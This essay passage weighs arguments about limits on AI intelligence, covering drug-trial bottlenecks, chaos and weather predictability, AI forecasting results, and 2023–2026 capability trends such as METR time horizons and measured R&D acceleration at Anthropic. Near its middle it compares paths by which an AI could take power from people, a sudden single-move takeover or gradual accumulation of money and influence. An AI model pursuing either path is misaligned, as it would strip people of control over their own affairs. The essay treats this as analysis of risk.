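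For example, suppose one candidate drug in 1,000 would work in patients, and a laboratory test passes 90 per cent of the drugs that work. If the test also passes 10 per cent of the useless ones, about 112 candidates go on to human trials for every drug that works. If it passes only 1 per cent of them, about 12 do. Putting ten times as many candidates through the worse test would find more good drugs, but companies would still have to try about 112 candidates in humans for each one.

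Eroom's law is not evidence of a ceiling on medical knowledge. Scannell notes that the number of possible chemical compounds is practically infinite and that many promising drug targets remain unexplored. The decline also stopped around 2010, and the number of drugs approved each year has since roughly doubled, partly because genetics has made it easier to build accurate laboratory models of rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. The recovery is small compared with the earlier fall, and the new drugs tend to suit fewer patients, but it shows that better tests can reverse the trend.

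### What more intelligence can speed up

Greater intelligence can help scientists choose better experiments, which can save decades. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Amodei, gives the example of the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to do research in biology, thinks there are many such connections that nobody has made yet. The example relies on hindsight, though, because it leaves out the leads from the 1980s that looked equally promising and went nowhere.

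An intelligent researcher can also design an experiment that answers several questions at once, or get more out of the results. Many AI systems doing research could run thousands of experiments in parallel with enough equipment. But each experiment takes time. Cell cultures can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and studies of people often take years. Some questions require instruments that nobody has built. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, took 14 years from approval to its first beam.

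Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, six of which are human trials. If unlimited intelligence reduced all the other work to nothing, the programme would still take six years, so it could be at most 1.7 times faster. This is Amdahl's law applied to medicine. To go further, someone has to change the trials:

| Time for other work | Time for trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | None |
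| 2 years | 6 years | 8 years | 1.25-fold |
| None | 6 years | 6 years | 1.7-fold |
| None | 3 years | 3 years | 3.3-fold |
| None | 1 year | 1 year | 10-fold |

The limit applies to how long each drug takes, not to how many drugs companies can develop at once. If AI let companies run a hundred such programmes in parallel, a hundred drugs could arrive after six years, given enough patients and money for the trials. Choosing better drugs to test would also help, because if AI doubled the share that succeed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments.

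The lung drug rentosertib is a real case to compare with the example. Insilico Medicine (2026) designed it with AI to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The company's software also identified the protein that the drug blocks. The company says the project took about 30 months to reach its first tests in people, which began in 2021. In July 2026 it announced the start of a Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. By then, human testing had taken at least four and a half years, nearly twice as long as all the earlier work, and the longest trial was still to come.

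If AI cut the four years of other work in the example to 30 months, the whole programme would still take eight and a half years, which is only 1.2 times as fast. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how long rentosertib would have taken without AI.

It is also too early to know whether the drug works. In the earlier Phase IIa trial, patients on 60 milligrams a day, the highest dose mentioned in the announcement, could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than before. Twelve weeks is a short time in a disease that progresses over years. *AI Meets IPF*, an article about the drug's development, notes that several other treatments for the disease have failed in late trials over the past decade. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that Insilico's chief executive told reporters rentosertib would be the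 first drug of its kind if it outperformed existing treatment and changed the course of the disease.

Scrip's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that Insilico planned to shorten its trials by going straight to Phase III in China and skipping Phase IIb, a mid-sized trial that often comes first. That can save years, but it means starting an expensive trial with less evidence. Any company could make the same choice for a drug designed without AI.

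### Simulation in place of experiment

AI would not have to wait for physical experiments if it could experiment in software. Programs learned to play Go at a superhuman level in roughly this way. The program plays against itself, the rules determine who won, and training makes the moves that led to victory more likely in later games. It can play millions of games without a physical board, and each is as informative as a real game because the simulation contains all the rules of Go.

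Nobody has a complete set of rules for how the human body works, so a simulated drug trial can only include the biology that people already know or that a model has learned from earlier measurements. If a side effect is missing from the simulation, running the simulation a million times will not reveal it. This is Hartmann's objection, and it is sound for systems that people understand poorly.

We understand many systems well enough for simulation to save a lot of work. Chip designers test circuits in software before they pay a factory to make them. In the 2025 essay *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps*, Dasey accepts that virtual laboratories work where the simulation closely matches reality. He expects them to fail where the goal is vague, where the whole system behaves in ways its parts do not reveal, or where people do not fully understand the system. Self-driving cars are a mixed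 case. Developers trained them extensively in simulation, but the cars took much longer to arrive than people had predicted, partly because real roads keep producing unusual situations.

The biggest success so far is AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that this would in some ways have taken experimenters millions of years of combined work. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had measured over decades. It mainly predicts a protein's final shape, and laboratory methods still give better information about some details that matter for drugs, such as the small molecules attached to the protein.

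Scannell accepts that the progress on protein structures is real, but argues that AI has made the most progress on steps that seldom hold back drug development. The hardest step is predicting what a drug will do in a patient. A simulator that did this would be one more test before human trials, so it would save time only if few useless drugs passed it. To make it accurate, developers would need data from experiments that already predict results in patients well, and no such experiments exist for many of the diseases that most need new drugs.

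### Amodei's forecast of a compressed century

Amodei argued that people should ask how much extra intelligence helps with each task, and what holds it back. He named five limiting factors:

- The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
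- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a very intelligent AI to predict much better than people can.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei and Hartmann therefore agreed on much of what slows science down. But Amodei expected AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with faster laboratory methods. He predicted that powerful AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He defined powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

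He based his forecast on the idea that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are new tools, such as better microscopes or ways to read and edit genes. He thought AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because a small number of talented people have tended to make them, often with little money. This suggested to him that ideas, rather than expensive equipment, were in short supply.

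Amodei did not expect progress to become 100 times faster from the start. He was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace. The difference is that some experiments have to be repeated several times in sequence, and a single year leaves too little time for that.

The same reasoning applies to his main forecast. If human trials take six years, a decade has room for only one full round, so a treatment based on that round's results could not finish its own trials before the decade ended. If trials take a year, up to ten rounds fit. Amodei thought trials could take about a year per drug. In his view, most trials are slow because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Detecting an effect three times as large takes only about a ninth as many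 patients. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which worked very well, took nine months to reach approval.

The vaccines are a favourable case, however, because during a pandemic enough people catch the disease within months to show whether a vaccine protects them. Dasey argues that the pace of medical trials depends on how fast the disease progresses and how long it takes to find patients and organise the work, and that doctors need years of evidence before they can trust a new kind of treatment. A trial of a highly effective preventive drug needs fewer patients, but if the disease takes ten years to develop, the trial may not be any shorter. Amodei recognised this problem in research on ageing, and hoped for reliable early signs in the body that would show whether a treatment was working. But researchers have to establish that those signs predict what happens to people decades later.

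Scannell's essay identifies a different weakness in Amodei's forecast, though it was not written as a reply to him. Accurate laboratory models would speed up drug development more than almost anything else, yet companies have little reason to pay for them, because once a trial proves that a new approach works, competitors can use it without having paid for the model that led to it. Scannell expected AI to have a modest effect on the industry in the near term, but he was mostly considering AI that finds patterns in existing data. Amodei meant AI that plans experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents new methods. Such an AI could make better models cheaper to develop, although it would still have to check them against results from patients.

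*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also expects a century of technological progress in less than a decade, despite delays from experiments and equipment. One reason is that the overall pace is an average across fields, so a slow field doesn't stop the rest. The paper expects mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development or particle physics.

### Mathematics and the laboratory in 2026

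Results from 2026 fit that expectation so far. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof without any physical experiment. People still have to confirm that the Lean version states the same result as the manuscript. OpenAI acknowledged that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. For those results, the slowest step is likely to be mathematicians reading the manuscripts.

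Laboratory science has produced fewer clear results, and credit for them is harder to assign. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic was claiming a biological discovery for its model (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If the group is right, the discovery depended on years of laboratory work and is weak evidence that AI can do without such work, though it might still show that AI can help interpret the results faster.

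AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine in this respect. Its experiments run on computers, and although training a large model can take months, researchers don't have to wait for a disease to progress. An AI could therefore become much better at designing AI while cures for slow diseases were still in trials. Hartmann's argument about scientific knowledge supports a limit on what AI can achieve in medicine more strongly than it supports a limit on how intelligent AI can become.

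## The predictability of the world

Hartmann's fifth limit, unpredictability, applies to what AI can achieve with its intelligence, not to how intelligent it can become. It would hardly slow the self-improvement loop, because AI researchers control the conditions of their experiments and can repeat them.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, makes a similar case in more detail. It defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan for it, so a limit on prediction is by definition a limit on intelligence. Whether or not intelligence is defined this way, the practical question is how much an AI could achieve in a world it can't predict far ahead.

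### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Nobody can measure the starting state perfectly, so every forecast begins with a small error. The prediction horizon is the time until that error becomes too large for the forecast to be useful.

Let δ₀ be the initial error, Δ the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and D the time an error takes to double. After n doublings the error is 2ⁿ × δ₀. It reaches Δ when 2ⁿ equals Δ/δ₀, so the horizon is the number of doublings between the two errors, multiplied by the time each one takes:

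prediction horizon = D × log₂(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose errors double every two days and the initial error is a thousandth of the largest tolerable error. The error reaches that limit after about ten doublings, so forecasts are usable for about 20 days. Each thousandfold improvement in the precision of the instruments would add about 20 days. To forecast a year ahead, the initial error would have to be about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the tolerable one.

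*Limits of the Technological Singularity* demonstrates this with a simple rule that squares a number, subtracts 1.9, and repeats with the result. Starting from 0.5, the results never settle into a pattern. In one test, the prediction horizon was 49 steps with an initial error of one ten-billionth. Making the error a million times smaller extended it only to 74.

Chaos makes a system's exact path hard to predict, but it often leaves averages and ranges predictable. In this example the number always stays between −2 and 2. Similarly, nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

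### Lorenz's stronger limit

According to the formula, better measurements always let us predict somewhat further ahead. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in some systems, better measurements eventually stop extending the forecast. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) discusses his idea, which applies to fluids that move on many scales at once. The atmosphere is one example, since large weather systems contain smaller and smaller eddies. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so errors in them also grow faster.

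In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as large changes in about 63 per cent of the time. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from eddies half the size of the largest weather systems to the largest systems themselves. The step before that takes 3.1 days, the one before that 2 days, and so on. Even if the error starts in an infinitely small eddy, the total is finite:

5 + 3.1 + 2 + 1.3 + … ≈ 13.5 days

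A forecaster who measured everything down to about a thousandth of the size of the largest systems would already be within about three hours of this limit, so better measurement could extend the forecast by no more than that. In an ordinary chaotic system, by contrast, each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds as much time as the last.

If the real atmosphere behaves this way, the limit applies to any forecaster, however intelligent, and is an example of what Ord called the limits of intelligence itself.

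### How far ahead weather forecasts work

Hartmann wrote that people can't predict the weather more than three days in advance. That limit is much too low for large-scale weather patterns. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that one version of the AI model Pangu-Weather makes useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead. A forecast counted as useful if its predicted departures from normal conditions had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones. The test used the pressure pattern about five kilometres up, which is easier to predict than a local shower.

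*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) collects earlier estimates of how far ahead the weather could be forecast and adds a new result. The table lists these with Hartmann's figure and the Pangu-Weather result. The figures are only roughly comparable because researchers defined the forecast horizon differently.

| Forecast or estimate | Horizon |
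|---|---|
| Hartmann's figure | 3 days |
| Pangu-Weather, one-day steps | 9.3 days |
| Initial errors ten times smaller than today's, middle latitudes | About 15 days |
| Simulations with almost perfect starting data, middle latitudes | 17 days |
| The same simulations, tropics | More than 20 days |
| Averages of many forecasts | About 23 days |
| GraphCast, with starting data adjusted after the event | 27.5 days |

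The last figure comes from a test of GraphCast, another AI weather model. Vonich and Hakim repeatedly adjusted the starting data for its 2020 forecasts so that the forecasts matched the actual weather. For 732 starting times, this cut the average error after ten days by 86 per cent. In a set of 61 forecasts, which they adjusted over a longer period, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on knowing the later weather. The result shows that starting data exist from which GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for almost four weeks, but not how to find them in advance. Some of the adjustments probably compensated for flaws in GraphCast rather than errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted data to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for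 GraphCast.

The atmosphere may be more predictable at large scales than Lorenz's argument implies, because errors in small eddies may have little effect on large weather systems. But GraphCast can't be used to test this directly, since it works on a coarse grid and doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of small errors. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) notes that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce it either, and that sets of Pangu-Weather forecasts understate how uncertain the weather is.

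Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing error growth to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. An AI model can learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without reproducing the errors they cause. This improves its forecasts but makes its behaviour poor evidence about the real limit of predictability. The team compared versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in steps of different lengths. The version with one-hour steps showed rapid error growth much like that in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days instead of 9.3.

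An earlier estimate was that forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely matched today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns in how the weather changes. A limit on one forecasting method may therefore not apply to another, which is a reason for caution when predicting what AI can't do.

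### Too many possible futures

Hartmann's second reason for doubting that AI could outwit people was what he called the combinatorial explosion. If ten things can happen at each step, there are 100 possible futures after two steps and 10 billion after ten. A computer that examines 1,000 times as many futures can look only three steps further ahead. As with chaos, foresight grows only linearly when effort grows exponentially.

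*Limits of the Technological Singularity* tests this in chess, using the program Stockfish and 100 positions from the middle of games. The standard for each was the three moves Stockfish ranked highest after searching about 17 billion positions. A search of 8 million positions was about as likely to find one of these moves as a search of a billion.

The experiment judged Stockfish against its own deeper searches, so it couldn't reveal good moves that Stockfish overlooks at any depth. Such moves seem to exist, because the paper reports that AlphaZero decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. AlphaZero's advantage came from judging positions better, which let it ignore most possible futures.

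The writer Gwern Branwen answers a related argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold had argued that many important problems become so hard as they grow that even a very powerful AI could solve only slightly larger ones than people can. Branwen added the steps needed to reach their conclusion: solving slightly larger problems brings slightly greater rewards, and slightly greater rewards have small effects in the long run. He objected to almost every step:

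- The proofs of difficulty usually concern perfect solutions to the worst cases. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is extremely hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length.
- Two solvers can face the same kind of difficulty and still differ greatly in speed, and an AI can also obtain more computers.
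- People can change the problem. Warehouse robots see worse than human workers do, so companies put markings on the floor to guide them.
- Small advantages can have large effects, especially in competition, and they add up over time.

Repetition can turn a large advantage into near certainty. Branwen illustrated this by comparing the world chess champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak with the best program of 2016. Their ratings implied that the program would score about 94 per cent against him. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. This calculation ignores draws.

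Branwen wasn't replying to Hartmann, and his first objection is weaker against chaos than against difficult calculations. A route that is 0.05 per cent too long is almost as good as the best one, but in a chaotic system, a starting measurement that is 0.05 per cent off eventually produces a forecast no better than a guess, and faster calculation can't recover the missing information. Branwen's point about small advantages still applies, because an AI only has to predict slightly better than its rivals.

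### Forecasting human affairs

Politics and business are harder to model than the weather, because people react to forecasts and to each other. In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that much of the error in such tasks comes from chance, and that trained people already perform close to the best possible level.

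Human forecasters differ a great deal in skill. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues looked at "superforecasters", the most accurate people in forecasting competitions. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters had therefore clearly not reached the limit of predictability, though superforecasters might have.

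In February 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its community of users by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. The evidence since then is mixed:

| Test in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament, January to April, with 173 AI forecasters and 297 scored questions | Professionals still ahead |
| Spring Metaculus Cup | People first and second, an AI third |
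| ForecastBench, July | AI and superforecasters statistically indistinguishable |
| Summer Metaculus Cup, September | AIs first, second and fifth |

The first result comes from Metaculus itself. The forum post *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that Metaculus's professional team had beaten the team of AIs in every comparison up to then. The July result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test.

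The Cup, which is open to both people and AIs, has only about fifty questions a season, so luck matters a lot. An AI built by the company Preseen came third in spring but did not make the top five in summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Even so, the summer result surprised forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus users had put the chance that an AI would win at 15 per cent.

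*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have refuted or soon will. That verdict is premature for forecasting. AI could match the best individuals without meaningfully outperforming a team of trained people with tools, and the professional team was still winning in the available comparisons. But the prediction could fail soon. Astral Codex Ten suggests watching whether AI levels off at the level of the best people or keeps improving, and expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

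These tests also leave out a skill that an AI would need for planning, which is predicting what would happen after each possible action. Most of their questions are about what will happen. In an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, although a better test was under way.

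### Control without long forecasts

Power often doesn't depend on seeing far ahead, but Hartmann had to assume it does to conclude that unpredictability limits power. Someone balancing a broom upright on one palm can't predict where it will lean in a minute, but only has to notice which way it is leaning now and move the hand to correct it. Engineers call this feedback control.

Suppose the broom's tilt doubles every half-second and the person corrects it every tenth of a second. Between corrections the tilt grows by about 15 per cent. Removing 13 per cent of it each time keeps it steady, and removing more brings the broom upright. If the person looked away for five seconds, the tilt would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold, unless the broom fell first.

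The controller therefore only has to forecast as far as its next correction. It also needs to measure the system quickly and be able to push it hard enough. A faster AI has an advantage even if it can't forecast any further ahead, because it can correct errors while they are still small.

Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann gave a lecture on the weather. In the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase, which Branwen quotes, he said people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. The hope was that a small push at the right moment could have a large effect. Nobody has learned to control the weather this way, partly because it is hard to know which push would work. Feedback works much better for a factory, a power grid or a company's prices, where someone can measure the results and adjust.

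### How small advantages add up

A second way to gain power in an unpredictable world is to make many decisions that are each only slightly better than chance. Suppose a player has a 51 per cent chance of winning each round of a game and bets the same amount every time. Nobody can predict the next round with any confidence, but the total becomes more and more predictable:

| Rounds played | Chance that the player is ahead |
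|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

After 10,000 rounds, the player has on average won 200 more rounds than they have lost, and luck typically changes that difference by about 100. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. Casinos make money the same way, without being able to predict a single spin of the roulette wheel.

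The player can do even better by reinvesting. If they bet 2 per cent of their current money each round, it typically grows about sevenfold over 10,000 rounds and about fiftyfold over 20,000. This growth is exponential even though the rounds never become easier to predict. So unpredictability alone does not make power grow logistically, contrary to Hartmann's claim.

Something else may still stop the growth, as the size of the market did for one of Preseen's founders. He used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million, nearly 16 doublings, in seven months on Kalshi, a website where people bet on future events. When Astral Codex Ten asked whether he could do it again over the next seven months, he said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and competitors with similar AIs had arrived. His success was exceptional, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI forecaster earns.

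*Limits of the Technological Singularity* accepts that small advantages can matter, giving the example of a machine that dominates trading because it predicts the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals. This concession weakens the paper's conclusion, because power often depends on being better than others rather than on absolute ability. Chaos limits everyone's foresight, including the foresight of the people an AI competes with.

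### When small advantages fail

A small advantage helps little in a decision that comes only once. A player with a 51 per cent chance of winning a single round still loses 49 per cent of the time. The advantage also helps little if the player bets everything in every round, because one loss ends the game. At 51 per cent a round, the chance of surviving ten rounds is about 1 in 840.

Repetition also can't correct a mistake that affects every round. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the player has misunderstood the rules and wins only 49 per cent of rounds. However many rounds they play, their chance of ending up ahead never rises above 80 per cent. A player who tracks the results may discover the mistake, but only if the results arrive soon enough and the rules don't change in the meantime.

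AI predicts less well where the past is a poor guide. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite research in which physics-based models beat AI models at forecasting record-breaking weather. Astral Codex Ten raises similar doubts about AI forecasts of long-term or very unusual events, since researchers have tested AI mostly on ordinary questions about the near future. Opponents can also make the past a poor guide by changing the rules once they notice they are losing.

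These conditions matter for the sudden takeover that Hartmann wanted to rule out. An AI that tried to overpower people in a single move would face a new situation, with opponents whose reactions it couldn't fully predict and perhaps no chance to correct a mistake. Unpredictability is a real obstacle to that plan, but a much smaller one to an AI that gained money and influence through thousands of ordinary decisions. People would, however, have more time to notice and respond to the gradual approach.

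## What AI progress since 2023 shows

Hartmann expected AI to run into its limits "quite soon". He thought the last steps would take much longer than the first, and that AI would stop near the level of one extremely intelligent person who held all human knowledge in their head. He gave no dates, so his forecast can't be proved wrong in any particular year. But by November 2026, three and a half years after he wrote, the main measures of AI capability showed no levelling off, and the later steps had come faster than the earlier ones. His claim about where AI would stop is harder to check, because most tests only cover things that people can do.

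### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives the clearest record of growth.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
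| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | Roughly 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

METR (2026) published the figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 in January, before it corrected a statistical mistake that had made recent models look somewhat better than they were. The last figure comes from a newer set of tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites it from a report in The Information.

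If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled 9.4 times in 42 months. Each doubling took nearly six months before February 2025 and about three and a half months afterwards, whereas Hartmann expected the doublings to slow down.

Part of this speed-up comes from changes in the tests. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The revision cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about seven months.

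The tests also became too easy. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When a model fails very few tasks, the results give little information about where it would start to fail. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration might not be real. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) described Claude Mythos Preview as reaching the upper limit of what METR could measure. In May METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

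On 20 November, METR published a new version of its tests with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal, the time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months. The earlier 16-hour limit was due to the tests rather than the models.

### The capabilities index and two hard benchmarks

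The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI's scores for leading models also show faster progress in the later years:

| Model | Date | Score | Points gained per year since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

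Rates between individual models depend on which models one compares. Epoch AI's trend line rises 14 points a year from late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues, much as Ord does, that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so the speed-up in the table may not be a speed-up in capability itself. This objection doesn't apply to the observation that models now complete many tasks that no model could complete in 2023.

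Some of those tasks come from benchmarks that experts designed to stay difficult. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems fourteen months later, and that Epoch AI then declared the benchmark saturated.

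ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The best AI score rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September. GPT-6 Astra achieved the September score, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The same model reached 99.9 per cent that day with supporting software that used features designed by OpenAI, so the score partly depends on the software around the model.

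Benchmark scores level off near 100 per cent even if the ability behind them grows steadily. Suppose a test consists of two-hour tasks, and a model with a time horizon of h hours completes a share h/(h + 2) of them. As the horizon doubles from 2 hours to 4, 8, 16 and 32, the score rises from 50 per cent to 67, 80, 89 and 94. The gains shrink even though the horizon keeps doubling, so someone who saw only the scores might conclude that AI was approaching its limit.

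An AI could get full marks on these benchmarks without exceeding Hartmann's ceiling. People can solve ARC-AGI-3, mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, and a week of skilled work is well within one person's ability. If their results hold up, the mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released in October are a better test of whether AI can go beyond existing human knowledge.

### What the record can and can't rule out

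The inputs to AI grew exponentially over the same years. Developers used more compute, data and researchers every year, so the record can't show what would happen if one of these stopped growing.

Even without that problem, an S-curve is hard to recognise from its early part. The table compares two logistic curves that both start at 1 and at first double at the same pace, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000,000.

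| Time passed, in initial doubling times | Level with a ceiling of 1,000 | Level with a ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7.94 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 |

After five doubling times, the two curves differ by only 3 per cent. If each doubling takes four months, the lower curve is about five days behind after 20 months. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, far too wide to reveal such a difference. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting logistic curves to its data, which is that small changes in the data lead to wildly different ceilings when only the early part of the curve is available.

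The record is evidence against some low ceilings on the time horizon, which is now almost 700 times GPT-4's. If the ceiling were 1,000 times GPT-4's horizon, or about 58 hours, growth on a logistic curve would by now have slowed to less than a third of its original rate. METR's data show no sign of such a slowdown, although faster growth in the inputs could have hidden some of it. A ceiling ten times today's horizon would have slowed growth by only a tenth, which nobody could detect yet.

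### Faster progress at Anthropic

Data from inside AI companies might reveal a constraint before it shows up in released models. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an unpublished version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had become 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

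METR staff then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main statistical result, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

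The estimated speed-up depends on the comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

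The cause is also uncertain. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, and was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

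Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September that the feedback loop was still too weak to make the acceleration self-sustaining. METR's finding doesn't contradict this, because a single doubling of the growth rate would not make the acceleration self-sustaining.

METR's most relevant finding for Hartmann's list was that it saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress within the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in its latest view.

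### Slower progress on real research

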